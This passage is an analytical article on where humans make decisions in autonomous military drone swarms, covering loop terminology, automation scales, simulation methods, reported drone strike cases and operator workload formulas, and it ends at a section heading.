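# Human control of autonomous military drone swarms: where the human decides, and what simulations show

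## Drone swarms, human roles and the kinds of simulation

A drone swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another and that a commander can task as a group. Armed forces want swarms to search large areas, guard perimeters, deceive or overwhelm air defences, and attack from several directions at once. The drones divide much of this work among themselves, which raises the question of what a person still decides, especially when the work includes an engagement (the use of force against one selected target).

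"Swarm" has no settled meaning. When the NATO-accredited Joint Air Power Competence Centre published *Defining the Swarm* (2022), the alliance had no agreed definition, and the article proposed a minimal one: a formation of multiple entities that display coordinated behaviour towards an objective. This covers only what an outsider can see, because a defender watching drones approach cannot tell how they coordinate. For human control, though, the inner workings matter most. In *Swarm Robotics*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020) distinguish having many systems from having systems that collaborate. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, a raid on Russian air bases in June 2025, used 117 quadcopters that Ukrainian operators piloted remotely, according to Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work*. The drones were not a swarm, despite their number,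 because the operators flew them separately.

Each additional separately flown drone needs its own pilot or part of a pilot's attention. In a swarm, algorithms handle formation, spacing, flight paths and the division of tasks. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli call direct control of the individual units impossible and counterproductive, and conclude that human involvement has to shift towards the swarm as a whole.

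### Centralised and decentralised coordination

In a centralised swarm, one command node collects reports from all the drones and assigns each drone its task. In a decentralised swarm, each drone follows its own rules and exchanges messages with the others, and the group's behaviour emerges from those exchanges. For example, the drones might hold an auction in which each bids for a task based on how efficiently it could do it.

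Some researchers use "swarm" only for decentralised groups. Hussein, Ghignone and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming*, define a swarm as a group that can organise itself through local interactions. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich (2026), in *Centralized Control Architecture for Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms*, use the word for any three or more unmanned platforms that pursue a shared objective under one command authority. The broader definition is more practical for military systems, because a group can receive its mission from a central node and still manage spacing and collision avoidance locally.

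A swarm's architecture affects what a person can do. In a centralised swarm, as Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich describe it, the operator deals with a single decision-making entity and can approve its decisions or watch them in real time. In a decentralised one, they consider it virtually impossible for a person to take an active part in decisions, so the operator can only set limits beforehand and review behaviour afterwards. That seems too strong, because a designer could let the drones search in a fully decentralised way and still make each of them wait for a person's approval before an engagement. The operator would no longer be able to see easily why the group is doing what it does.

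They also claim in their abstract that centralised designs perform best on every metric, but their comparison rates these designs only "medium" for fault tolerance and robust communication, even with backup nodes, and rates decentralised and hybrid designs "high" on both. All these ratings are qualitative judgements drawn from the literature, so they are better evidence of a plausible pattern than of its size.

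Hussein and colleagues note that a swarm's decision cycle is normally orders of magnitude faster than a human's, a mismatch present in both architectures.

### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for the human role, such as a human "in" or "on" the loop, come from control engineering, where a loop runs from sensor to controller to actuator and back. *Humanwashing* (2026) traces the human version to an early drawing by the engineer Thomas Sheridan and colleagues, in which an extended circuit adds a person to a loop that could run without one. The essay argues that these terms reveal little about who controls what. Part of the trouble is that, in everyday speech, being "in the loop" means only being kept informed.

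*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines human roles by their causal effect on the output rather than by spatial position. A human is in the loop if the process cannot produce its output without that person's contribution, and on the loop if the process produces its output by default but the person can prevent or change it. The third term, out of the loop, describes a system that acts when nobody can intervene in time.

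If the person does nothing, a system with a human in the loop waits, while one with a human on the loop goes ahead. With the human out of the loop, the system goes ahead whatever the person does.

The answer can differ from one function to the next within the same swarm. Suppose a unit sends twelve drones into a valley to look for mobile rocket launchers:

- **Navigation.** The drones plan their own paths and avoid trees and each other within fractions of a second. No operator could step in that fast, so for collision avoidance the human is out of the loop.
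- **Target selection.** Software compares the camera images, picks out one vehicle as a probable launcher and sends three drones to follow it. The operator sees the choice on a map and can cancel it. If the operator does nothing, the drones keep following, so the human is on the loop.
- **Release of force.** No drone may strike until the operator approves that particular engagement. If the operator walks away from the screen, nobody gets hit. The human is in the loop.

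Whether this swarm is "human-in-the-loop" depends on which function is meant, so a manufacturer could truthfully use any of the three labels. If the unit changes one setting so that a strike goes ahead unless the operator objects within ten seconds, the human moves from "in" to "on" the loop for the release of force, even though the drones and their sensors stay the same.

Baum and Laux make the same point with a car that changes lanes only after its driver confirms, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could react. They add that a person who sets the braking thresholds in advance still exercises what they call anticipatory control. In the valley, a commander who draws the edge of the search area and bans flight over a village has shaped every path the drones will take. So people who are "out of the loop" at the moment of action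 may still have had plenty of influence beforehand.

Being in the loop does not guarantee judgement either. A person who clicks "approve" every time is a required step in the process but oversees nothing. The operator in the valley, however careful, knows the suspected launcher only through the images and labels that the swarm supplies. If the target-selection software mistook a timber lorry for a launcher, the operator's decision starts from that mistake. Baum and Laux distinguish judgement that a person forms independently of a machine from judgement formed through the machine's representations, and the second is a weaker check.

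### Supervisory control and levels of automation

The operator in that valley exercises supervisory control, setting goals and intervening now and then while automation does the continuous work. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, describe a human who intermittently gives commands to a computer and receives feedback from the process the computer controls. Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010), in *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, a review for the US Army, list Sheridan's five roles for the supervisor: planning the task, instructing the machine, monitoring it, intervening when something goes wrong, and learning from the outcome. How much monitoring and intervening a mission needs depends on how good the planning and instruction were.

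Much of this thinking began with research on remotely controlled submersibles, at a time when divers were reaching their limits and no robot could work alone. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) introduced a ten-level scale of automation that researchers still use. The table below roughly follows the version given by Chen and colleagues, and its last column shows the result of the do-nothing test for each level.

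| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person decides and acts | No action |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | No action |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | No action |
| 4 | Suggests one option | No action |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | No action |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | Action when the time runs out |
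| 7 | Acts, then informs the person as necessary | Action |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Action |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program so determines | Action |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | Action |

Baum and Laux object that the human role changes in kind between levels 5 and 6, which the scale's even numbering from 1 to 10 does not show. At level 5 the system acts only if the human approves, which the research literature calls management by consent. At level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes the action in time, which is called management by exception. Some fielded weapons, such as the Patriot air-defence missile, offer both modes. From level 7 upwards, how much control the human keeps depends on the function. An operator who is told only afterwards can often still reverse a change of flight path, but not a strike.

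A single number per system also can't show how automation differs between parts of a task. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits a task into four stages, each of which can have its own level: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. In the valley, the drones gather images and the software analyses them without human input, the decision to strike is at level 5, and the drone completes its flight automatically after approval.

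Two swarms with the same level at the decision stage can still give their operators very different jobs. One might show video from every vehicle, and the other a single red icon. Cummings and colleagues describe two comparable displays for assigning missiles to missions. Military personnel who tried them generally agreed that the detailed display caused too much work. With the graphical display, which used a search algorithm, they felt they lacked the detail to understand the problem fully. These results were preliminary, but designers of swarm displays must also choose how much detail to show.

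What those users missed is called situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and anticipating what comes next. For example, an operator might see a vehicle stop, realise that it is preparing to fire, and expect it to drive off a few minutes later. Hussein and colleagues explain that both low and high autonomy can damage this awareness, because low autonomy overloads the operator and high autonomy leaves the operator with too little to do. According to Chen and colleagues, supervision at the highest level of autonomy becomes a pure vigilance task, which leads to complacency and then errors.

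Situation awareness is difficult to measure. One standard technique is to question operators during a simulated task, but Cummings and colleagues report concerns that the questions may disrupt the task, or that operators may behave differently because they expect to be questioned. Asking operators to rate their own awareness has limited value because the ratings reveal more about how they judge themselves than about their actual awareness.

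### Four ways to simulate the person

Most of the evidence about human control of swarms comes from simulations, because live trials are expensive and limited by safety rules on test ranges. Some of the most important cases are also hard to stage live, such as when a threat is confirmed but the commander withholds permission. Four kinds of simulation are common, and they differ in what they use in place of the human.

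In an agent-based combat model, every drone, vehicle and soldier follows a set of rules and interacts with the others, often over thousands of runs. Modellers usually represent the human decision-maker as another rule or a number. They might assume, for example, that each strike waits thirty seconds for approval and that the approver spots 90 per cent of false targets. The model can then show how the battle would go under those assumptions, but not whether they are accurate.

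Discrete-event and queueing models, which jump from one event to the next, represent an operator who handles drones' requests one at a time while the rest wait. Suppose each of twelve drones needs 20 seconds of attention once every five minutes. The operator is then busy for 240 of every 300 seconds, so utilisation, the share of mission time spent busy, is 80 per cent. With fifteen drones it reaches 100 per cent. Queues form well before that point because requests come irregularly and sometimes bunch together. These models are good at finding overload, but the simplest ones leave out the effects of fatigue and haste on the operator's accuracy.

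In experiments with human participants, real people work with simulated vehicles. In one that Cummings and colleagues describe, operators supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight while new targets appeared every two or four minutes. Performance and situation awareness fell significantly at 16 missiles, at both target rates. Such experiments can also reveal mistakes that no modeller programmed into the simulation. Chen and colleagues cite a simulated supervision task in which about half of the participants followed a wrong diagnosis from an automated aid. However, the samples are small, the sessions are short, and participants know that nobody will die. Researchers often call these experiments "human-in-the-loop simulations", which means only that a real person takes part, even if that person has no more than a veto within the scenario.

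A digital twin runs a real system's software against modelled vehicles and surroundings. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which two drones and a ground vehicle guard a stretch of coast against an intruding drone. The vehicles run real autopilot code. Before an interceptor can leave, radar and radio detection must agree, a camera must confirm the threat, and a supervisor must authorise the response. The supervisor is a script that answers after a preset delay. Researchers can therefore use the twin to test what the system does when approval comes after ten seconds, but not to learn how long a real officer would need or how often that officer would be right.

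Even so, two of its results illustrate the central trade-off. Borghoff and colleagues fed the system forged radar, radio and camera reports of a drone that did not exist. In every run, the software combined these reports into a confirmed threat, and only the supervisor's refusal stopped the mission. In other runs, where an intruder was present in the simulation, they varied the delay before approval. The system released a mission in every run with a delay of up to ten seconds but in none with a delay of twenty seconds, because the evidence stayed valid for only about 18.5 seconds.

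A human decision can prevent errors, but it takes time and uses attention that the same person cannot give to another drone. A supervisor who needed twenty seconds to recognise the forgery would have stopped the false alarm, but the same delay would have let the real intruder through.

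## Where a human decision can be placed, from planning to strike

In the coastal simulation by Borghoff and colleagues, the supervisor had one chance to refuse, after the sensors had jointly identified a threat and before an interceptor left. In an actual mission, people can decide at more points. They can set rules and limits before launch, mark out a search area and list the permitted types of target, confirm a particular target, authorize force against it, call off the attack during the final approach, and review the outcome afterwards. Until impact, the person usually knows more about the actual target at each step but has less time to act on that knowledge.

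### Before launch

Some of the most important choices come years before a mission. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) describes the five stages of Australia's official system of control for autonomous weapons. The first covers law, policy and design, and determines the weapon's functions and safeguards. The second covers testing, legal review and the training of personnel. In the third, government and military leaders give strategic guidance and choose the weapons and their operating parameters. In the fourth, the government approves deployment. The fifth is the decision to employ the weapon, and only at this stage do commanders work with targeting permissions and rules of engagement for the operation itself.

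People who make decisions at the early stages know how the weapon generally performs. They may know how often its software confused lorries with rocket launchers in tests, or how far its fragments fly. They have weeks or months to consult lawyers and engineers, and they can still undo everything, because a bad rule can simply be rewritten. They are well placed to catch faults that would recur on every mission, but they can't foresee the circumstances of a particular strike, such as a family stopping for lunch beside the launcher.

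The search area and the list of target types apply to a single mission. In the valley with the rocket launchers, the commander who draws the boundary has a map, recent reconnaissance and perhaps an hour. That is enough to keep the drones away from a village, a road full of refugees or a friendly patrol. The commander can change the boundary until launch, or after launch if the drones still receive messages.

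A geographic boundary is a fairly dependable limit because a drone with working navigation only has to compare its position with a line. A limit on target type is less dependable because the software has to recognise the target. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, points out that developers train these models on what a category of target looks like and never show them the actual object. A commander who permits strikes on "launchers" therefore permits strikes on anything the software labels a launcher.

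### Confirming a target and releasing force

Once a drone has found a possible target, a person can check whether the software has labeled it correctly (confirmation) and decide whether to strike it now (release). One click can do both, but a correctly identified target may still be wrong to strike at that moment, for example if the vehicle is a real launcher but a school bus is driving past.

The person now has evidence about this vehicle, usually camera images, a label and a position. They have seconds to minutes to decide, depending on how soon the target may leave and how quickly the evidence becomes outdated. A mistaken confirmation is easy to reverse if it only sends drones to follow the vehicle, but once the weapon is released, only an abort can stop the strike. A careful look can catch a wrong label, a target outside the permitted area, or bystanders in the images.

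One example is a June 2026 trial in Swarm Forge, a Pentagon programme that tests drone swarms from competing companies. According to InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian rendering of Katrina Manson's report for Bloomberg, the drones had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones. Some proposed attacking white Chevrolet pickups, which were civilian and outside the designated area, but military commanders rejected the proposals. An unnamed defence official thought the software had fallen back on earlier training, in which it had learned to identify white Toyota Hiluxes in the desert.

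This is one official's anecdote, and it gives no count of bad proposals that commanders accepted. Still, the drones' proposals broke both limits that people had set beforehand, on target type and area, and the later check stopped them. The official described the commanders in these trials as "on" the loop because the drones can find and attack a target autonomously. But the official also said that a strike has to wait for a commander to confirm the target. If so, the commander is in the loop for that strike by the definitions used here.

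A person asked to confirm a strike can catch a mistake only if something in the evidence looks wrong. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes a decision he made as a US Army Ranger platoon leader in Afghanistan in 2009, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. No drones were involved, but an operator whose drones all report the same thing is in a similar position, and their agreement is even weaker evidence if they all run the same recognition software. Ramos wants people to keep making the lethal decision, but he grants that AI that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome.

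Software can take over the release step as well. TechSpot, citing Wired, describes a test by the company Scout AI in which an off-road vehicle drove to a waypoint and launched drones towards an unarmed truck. One drone then received "computational clearance" to detonate, without real-time human intervention. So a log entry of "cleared" may record a program's output rather than a human decision.

Drones can also set the timing of an attack. *Drone Swarms Go to War* reports that Ukrainian squads of armed drones decide among themselves which will attack first and when. A person who approves a target for such a squad does so before the attack time is set, so the release decision gives that person less control over when the strike happens.

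### The final approach

A person deciding whether to abort during the final approach can have the best information of the whole mission, because the camera is getting closer to the target. A shape that looked like a launcher from a kilometre away may turn out to be a lorry with a crane, or someone may walk into view. But at an assumed 20 metres per second, a drone covers 200 metres in ten seconds, so from that distance the person has at most ten seconds to notice the problem, decide and send the command. If the person aborts in time, the drone still has to take its explosive somewhere else.

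An abort is also the only remedy for flight errors. On 6 July 2026 a small winged Russian drone crashed into a wall in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia while heading for a petrol station, and the wreckage killed three civilians, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian account of reporting by The New York Times. Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that people had programmed the drone to destroy propane tanks at the station and that it flew without a link to an operator. Perfect recognition of the tanks would not have saved the three civilians. An operator with a live picture might have steered the drone away, though perhaps not in time.

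Lorenz Meier, chief executive of the drone software company Auterion, says in an interview on the website of MEXC that if his swarm loses one drone, another automatically takes over its target. This makes the swarm harder to defeat, but it could also make an attack harder to abort. An operator who wants to spare a target may have to cancel the attack for the whole swarm, since another drone could replace the one that was stopped.

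The last moment when a human can decide may change during a flight. In Operation Spiderweb, the remote pilots could in principle have turned their quadcopters away until impact. If the signal lagged or failed, Scientific American explains, onboard software took over and the drone struck once its camera image matched a preprogrammed target. In that case, the drone's programmers and planners had made the last human decision about its target before launch.

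### Review afterwards

After a strike, reviewers have days or months to examine it, and they may know what the drone hit and who died. They can't undo the strike, but they can retrain the recognition software, withdraw a weapon, change the rules for the next mission or hold somebody responsible. Review is best at finding repeated errors, such as a tendency to target white pickups, which a single operator might dismiss as a one-off.

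All of this depends on records. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) warns that drones that work with little or no data link may leave few operator logs or video feeds. A drone that explodes on its target may also destroy its own recorder. In the Zaporizhzhia case, Ukrainian investigators had to work from the wreckage of that attack and several others. According to Tu.no, they believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target. Even if they are right, wreckage is weak evidence of what the drone's camera saw in its last seconds.

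### Auterion, Sweden and Bakhmut

Three recent cases put the last required human decision in different places. The evidence for them is also of very different quality.

The best documented example is Auterion's demonstration on a farm in Maryland, which Bloomberg reported in August 2026. According to InternetUA's account of the report, five small quadcopters carrying chalk instead of explosives took off, formed a V and flew at a working British tank from the Cold War. The operator enlarged the image from the lead drone's camera, marked five patches of pixels on the tank, lifted a safety cover and pressed one button. Each drone locked on to its own patch, which it could follow if the tank moved, and flew the last 200 metres without human control. The drones hit the side of the tank one after another.

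Here a person looked at the actual target and chose it seconds before the strike. The software then only had to track a patch of pixels, a far narrower task than deciding what counts as a tank. Manson compared the drones in this phase to inexorable missiles, but that comparison does not establish whether the operator could still have called them off.

This was separate from the live-fire test in Florida in January 2026, which also used Auterion's software. A defence official told DefenseScoop (2026) that a single operator there commanded three different types of drone to strike targets almost simultaneously. Auterion says they destroyed three separate targets, which InternetUA identifies as inflatable tanks. An operator has to make only one judgement when five drones attack one tank, but three when there are three targets, even if they are all made on the same screen. In a military exercise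 shown in Rozouvan's *Auterion's Nemyx software capable of supporting hundreds of UAVs in swarm*, an operator marked four vehicles and the drones then engaged them independently. An operator who marks one of the four by mistake sends drones to attack it along with the three correct targets.

Meier told Bloomberg that a human commander currently always checks each target the AI finds before the drone may strike, but that the technology can already run the whole process without a person. He calls the choice between the two a political decision. So the human check in Auterion's system depends on how the customer uses it.

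The Swedish test used one drone, so it is evidence about target selection, not about swarms. Over a snowy test range in January 2026, a small BAE Systems drone running software from Scaleout Systems detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and attacked it with an explosive charge. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом сам обрав ціль* (2026) gives these details in its summary of a TechRadar article. That article, Amir's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (2026), adds in its headline that the drone relied on a map drawn by people.

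People had set the parameters and pressed start. A pilot stood by on a continuous link and never intervened, so by the usual definitions the human was on the loop. But the software did not need the link to choose or attack a target, so jamming the link would have put the human out of the loop without any change to the drone's program. BAE's press release about the three-day event did not mention the strike.

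The Bakhmut case is the most extreme and the least certain. Around mid-2024, Ukrainian forces reportedly sent ten drones towards Russian positions near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut. The drones are said to have cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and attacked without any further human decision. Castellanos-Jankiewicz, citing New Scientist's report, treats the attack as fact and says it killed at least two people. Small Wars Journal, however, traces the claim to Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, and notes that the government in Kyiv has not confirmed it. Castellanos-Jankiewicz quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying that, after a launch, "we know everything will be dead" within the area people have chosen.

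The account seems plausible but unproven. Nothing in it looks technically far-fetched after the Swedish test, but a drone maker has an interest in such a story, and drones that have cut their link send back no video to check. It would also be an exception, because Ukrainian systems typically do not find, select and engage targets entirely by themselves, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS.

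| | Auterion, Maryland | Scaleout and BAE, Sweden | Near Bakhmut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones | Five | One | Ten |
| Who chose the individual target | The operator, on live video | Software, from several objects | Software, reportedly |
| Last required human act | Marking five points and pressing a button | Setting the limits and pressing start | Choosing the area and launching |
| Chance to intervene afterwards | A few seconds at most | A pilot on a live link | None, if the link was cut |
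| Basis of the account | Bloomberg's reporting from the farm | TechRadar's report of a company test | The claim of one drone developer |

In Maryland, the target could have been wrong only if the operator misidentified what was on the screen. In Sweden, the standby pilot could have caught a mistake by the software. Near Bakhmut, if the account is right, no human could have caught the software mistaking someone in the area for a soldier.

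### Advance control directives

In the Bakhmut account, people made their last decision before launch. Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposes an advance control directive, a document in which a commander decides beforehand what an autonomous system may do while nobody can intervene. It is meant to make such a decision thorough enough to carry moral and legal responsibility. She models it on the advance care directive, which patients have used since the 1970s to record which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer speak for themselves.

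Most of the proposal concerns preparation. A commander works with lawyers, technologists, decision scientists, and experts in simulation and operations to build a digital twin of the battlefield and run scenarios at a pace people can follow. For a system that acts faster than people can think, such as an automatic defence against cyberattacks, they slow the simulation down and work through each decision. For an undersea drone that does almost nothing for weeks, they speed it up. For a swarm, they run many fast simulations with different risks and study the spread of results. They adjust the limits after each round, and the commander signs only when confident of how the system will behave.

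Devitt suggests that the directive describe the system and the conditions in which it works, the authorised missions, the legal framework, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for each function. It would also cover safety procedures, the recovery of damaged vehicles, and the records the system must keep for review. Specifying what the system must not do, and when it should not act, matters as much as specifying what it may do. For example, someone must decide beforehand whether an autonomous vessel on a secret mission should help a stranded boat if doing so would reveal its position.

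For the valley, a directive might permit strikes on launchers between the two ridges until dusk, forbid any strike with a person visible within 100 metres, and recall the drones if fog closes in. This is much better than a box on a map because the commander has to consider fog and bystanders during planning, with a lawyer present, and investigators can later compare the directive with what happened. Devitt claims that if an autonomous weapon is justified, it should have a directive. She does not argue that any particular weapon is justified.

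Devitt acknowledges weaknesses in the medical precedent. Advance care directives have shown some use, for example with dementia patients, but much evidence suggests that they fail to improve the outcomes that matter. Conditions near the end of life change quickly, and few conversations beforehand are detailed enough to cover what happens. She replies that people can restrict an autonomous system to a subset of functions, and that the system can't revise or deviate from what its commander authorised.

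Restricting the functions solves part of the problem, because with fewer permitted actions, there are fewer situations to foresee. But the medical difficulty she describes comes largely from circumstances nobody foresaw, in which a doctor can at least stop and think again. A machine that never deviates will carry out the plan even when it does not fit the situation. Devitt also cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed phased plan nearly led British forces to disaster.

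Medical consent also differs from a commander's directive in who bears the risk. A patient signs for treatment of their own body. A commander who signs a directive risks prosecution and, as Devitt says, moral injury, the lasting distress of having caused harm one believes was wrong. The people in the valley risk their lives but have no part in the directive. The value of the signature also depends on what the commander has been told. By Devitt's reasoning, a commander whose staff hold back bad test results has not made a free decision.

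### What can change between the decision and the strike

Devitt observes that someone who plants a garden still feels responsible for the harvest six months later. In the same way, a commander can be responsible for a strike that follows from an order given that morning. But even a careful early decision is usually less effective at stopping errors than one made just before the strike, because too much can change in between.

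The target can drive away and another vehicle can park in its place. Soldiers can surrender or be wounded, and so no longer be lawful targets. Civilians can arrive, friendly troops can advance, or a ceasefire can begin. The enemy can put out decoys, and the drone can lose a sensor.

A check for civilians that is nearly sufficient ten seconds before impact can be much less reliable if it is made half an hour before. If civilians come within range of a target at random moments, once an hour on average, the probability that at least one group arrives within t hours is 1 − e^(−t). That is about 0.3 per cent in the ten seconds of a final approach, 3 per cent in two minutes and 39 per cent in half an hour. The hourly rate is invented, and real arrivals bunch together, for instance when a school lets out.

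A rule can make up for some of this. The directive for the valley forbids strikes with a person visible within 100 metres, so if the camera detects a family arriving, the attack should stop even if no commander knows of them. But the early decision will match the late one only if the commander foresaw every change that would have altered the late decision, and the drone can detect each of those changes. The pickups in the June trial broke limits that people had foreseen. Devitt gives another example, a sensor that identifies cardboard cut-outs of wheels as a truck with 95 per cent confidence.

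How much is lost by deciding early therefore depends on the target. Bombers parked at an air base are large and distinctive, and the people near them are mostly military. Radars can be found by the signals they emit, which is why the Israeli Harpy, a drone in service since the 1990s, could hunt them autonomously long before modern image recognition. A family may live next door to a radar, but the radar itself is easy for software to identify. When the targets are individual soldiers in a contested town, nearly everything that makes a strike right or wrong can change within minutes, and much of it, such as an attempt to surrender, is hard to recognise through a camera. The Bakhmut account describes an early decision about this kind of target, for which timing matters most.

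A weakness of late decisions is that people make them in a hurry. Devitt argues that deliberate human reasoning does not speed up to match the machines, and Ramos's decision came after twenty hours of fighting. An operator with ten seconds can't weigh the military value of a launcher against the risk to a nearby farm, but can probably answer one prepared question, such as whether anybody is standing next to the vehicle. Commanders can work out that question beforehand by rehearsing the mission in simulation.

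## How many drones one operator can supervise separately

When each drone sends its own requests to the same operator, the number of drones that operator can supervise depends on how often requests arrive and how long each one takes to handle. An operator who has ten seconds to look for bystanders beside one launcher can't attend to another drone during that time.

Armed forces want each operator to supervise many drones. A guest commentary for RUSI, a London defence think tank, warns that NATO countries can't count on having enough people or training capacity to give every drone its own operator. One operator per drone is still the usual starting point. According to *GURU* (2026), US civil rules let a person fly only one small drone at a time without a waiver. In 2019 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, put the military baseline at one or more operators per aircraft.

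### The fan-out formula

Fan-out (FO) is the number of vehicles one operator can keep performing acceptably. Researchers first wrote a formula for it for ground robots, using neglect time (NT) and interaction time (IT). NT is how long a vehicle can work without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. IT is how long the operator then needs to restore acceptable performance, including the time to work out what is wrong and choose a remedy.

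Suppose a surveillance drone can search alone for 300 seconds and then needs 60 seconds of attention to receive a new area. Its full cycle lasts 360 seconds. The operator works on it for 60 of them and has the other 300 free, which is enough to serve five more drones in turn. That makes six in all:

FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1 = 300/60 + 1 = 6

Doubling the neglect time to 600 seconds or halving the interaction time to 30 seconds would raise the number of drones to 11. In this formula, smarter drones can therefore increase the number as much as quicker displays can.

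The answer of six depends on perfect timing. Each drone has to need help at the very moment the operator finishes with the previous one, and the operator has to work without a pause. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added wait time (WT), which a vehicle spends needing attention from an operator who is busy or has not noticed:

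FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If each drone in the example waits 40 seconds on average, the operator can supervise 300/(60 + 40) + 1 = 4 drones, two fewer than if none had to wait.

A drone may wait in a queue because the operator is helping another one, or it may circle with nothing to do because the operator has lost situation awareness and doesn't realise it needs help. Shorter interactions would reduce the first delay but do little about the second.

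The formula adds both kinds of waiting to the interaction time, which is questionable. Adding the time a drone waits unnoticed makes sense, because the operator's time may be going to waste. But while a drone waits in a queue, the operator is working on another drone, and the formula already includes that work. It therefore penalises queues too heavily for a planner who only wants to know how many drones one person can serve, though the penalty is more reasonable for one who worries about how long drones remain in trouble.

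### The four-drone experiment

Cummings and Mitchell measured these waits with 12 people, who each supervised four simulated armed drones on a mission to destroy enemy air defences. The drones followed planned routes by themselves, but the participants had to steer them around new threats, keep them on schedule for each target and answer questions from a simulated superior officer. At most levels of automation, the participants also had to give the commands to arm and fire.

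Nine of the 12 participants were serving officers or officer trainees, and nine had experience as pilots, but none had operated drones in service. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each took part in two 30-minute sessions, one with seven events that required a change of plan and one with 13 such events.

Each participant worked at one of four levels of automation. At the lowest, a text table listed the schedule and the next expected action. The second level showed the same information as a coloured timeline. At the third, the software also highlighted upcoming busy periods and recommended ways to spread out the work. At the highest, it armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

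Drones waited an average of 35 seconds in the queue for a participant's attention, and 264 seconds when the participant had not noticed that they needed it. In typical cases of those lapses, the participant forgot to arm and fire and left a drone circling, or let one fly into a threat area. Unnoticed drones accounted for 63 per cent of all waiting time in the calmer session and 72 per cent in the busier one.

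The researchers had to infer lost awareness from inactivity. They counted it when a drone had a problem and the participant was neither dealing with it nor doing anything else. A participant who was thinking about the problem without clicking could look the same in the mouse log, so the 264 seconds may include some thinking time. The waits also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 240 seconds. The simulation ran several times faster than a real strike mission, so planners can't apply these numbers to real missions.

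When Cummings and Mitchell put the data from the busier session into both formulas, the one that included waiting times predicted a capacity 36 per cent lower at the highest level of automation and up to 67 per cent lower at other levels. Even at the highest level, participants had to judge whether each attack was appropriate and reroute drones when the plan changed, and they overlooked some drones that needed help.

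At the third level, the computer's recommendations were meant to prevent overload. Unexpectedly, participants became so absorbed in using them to improve the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Under the revised formula, they could not effectively control even the four drones they had.

Each level had only three participants, so one unusually distractible person could have changed a level's result. Unnoticed waits differed by a statistically significant amount between the calmer and busier sessions, but not across the four levels. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that operators overlook drones, and do so more when plans keep changing, but poor evidence for the exact percentages or the ranking of the levels.

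*Teammates Instead of Tools* (2022) offers a firmer comparison, with 41 participants who each tried four levels of autonomy. They also supervised four simulated drones, but on five-minute reconnaissance missions where the main task was to label soldiers as friendly, enemy or neutral. Workload fell when the drones filled in the label, but it did not fall significantly when they only suggested one. Participants said they still had to check the picture and choose. Automation may therefore shorten an interaction only a little if the person has to repeat the machine's work.

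### Sixteen missiles and the 70 per cent threshold

One person can handle many more vehicles if each needs little attention. In the missile experiment described earlier, the 42 US Navy personnel redirected highly autonomous missiles in flight while doing secondary tasks of varying difficulty. They did significantly worse on three objective measures with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12.

The limit for this task was therefore above 12 and no higher than 16. Air traffic controllers show a similar decline, performing worse with 17 aircraft than with 10 or 11. The missile operators had no weapons to arm at each target and mostly had to act only when a new target appeared, so each missile had a long neglect time. This probably explains why operators could manage 12 missiles when four armed drones already caused long waits.

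The Navy results also supported a simpler rule, that performance falls significantly once operators are busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite other studies with the same finding. In the surveillance example, each drone takes 60 of every 360 seconds, or about 17 per cent of the operator's time. Four drones take 67 per cent and five take 83 per cent, so the limit under this rule is four. The wait-time formula also gave four, but only because the example happened to assume a wait of 40 seconds.

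Performance suffers even when the operator is free 30 per cent of the time, partly because requests bunch together. In the simplest queue model, where requests arrive at random and vary in length, the mean wait is IT × u/(1 − u), where IT is the mean interaction time and u is utilisation. If interactions average 60 seconds, the mean wait is 60 seconds at 50 per cent utilisation, 140 seconds at 70 per cent and 540 seconds at 90 per cent. Waits grow more slowly with only a few drones, because a drone already waiting can't join the queue again.

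The 70 per cent threshold is a rule of thumb from experiments with people, and nothing in that equation changes suddenly at that point. People also have to remember where they were and get their bearings again after each switch between vehicles.

Another limitation of utilisation is that a low value does not prove that the operator knows what is going on, although a high value is a good warning of overload. An operator who has overlooked three drones in trouble may be sitting still and appear to have plenty of spare time. Such oversights were the largest source of delay in the four-drone experiment.

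### Independence and other assumptions

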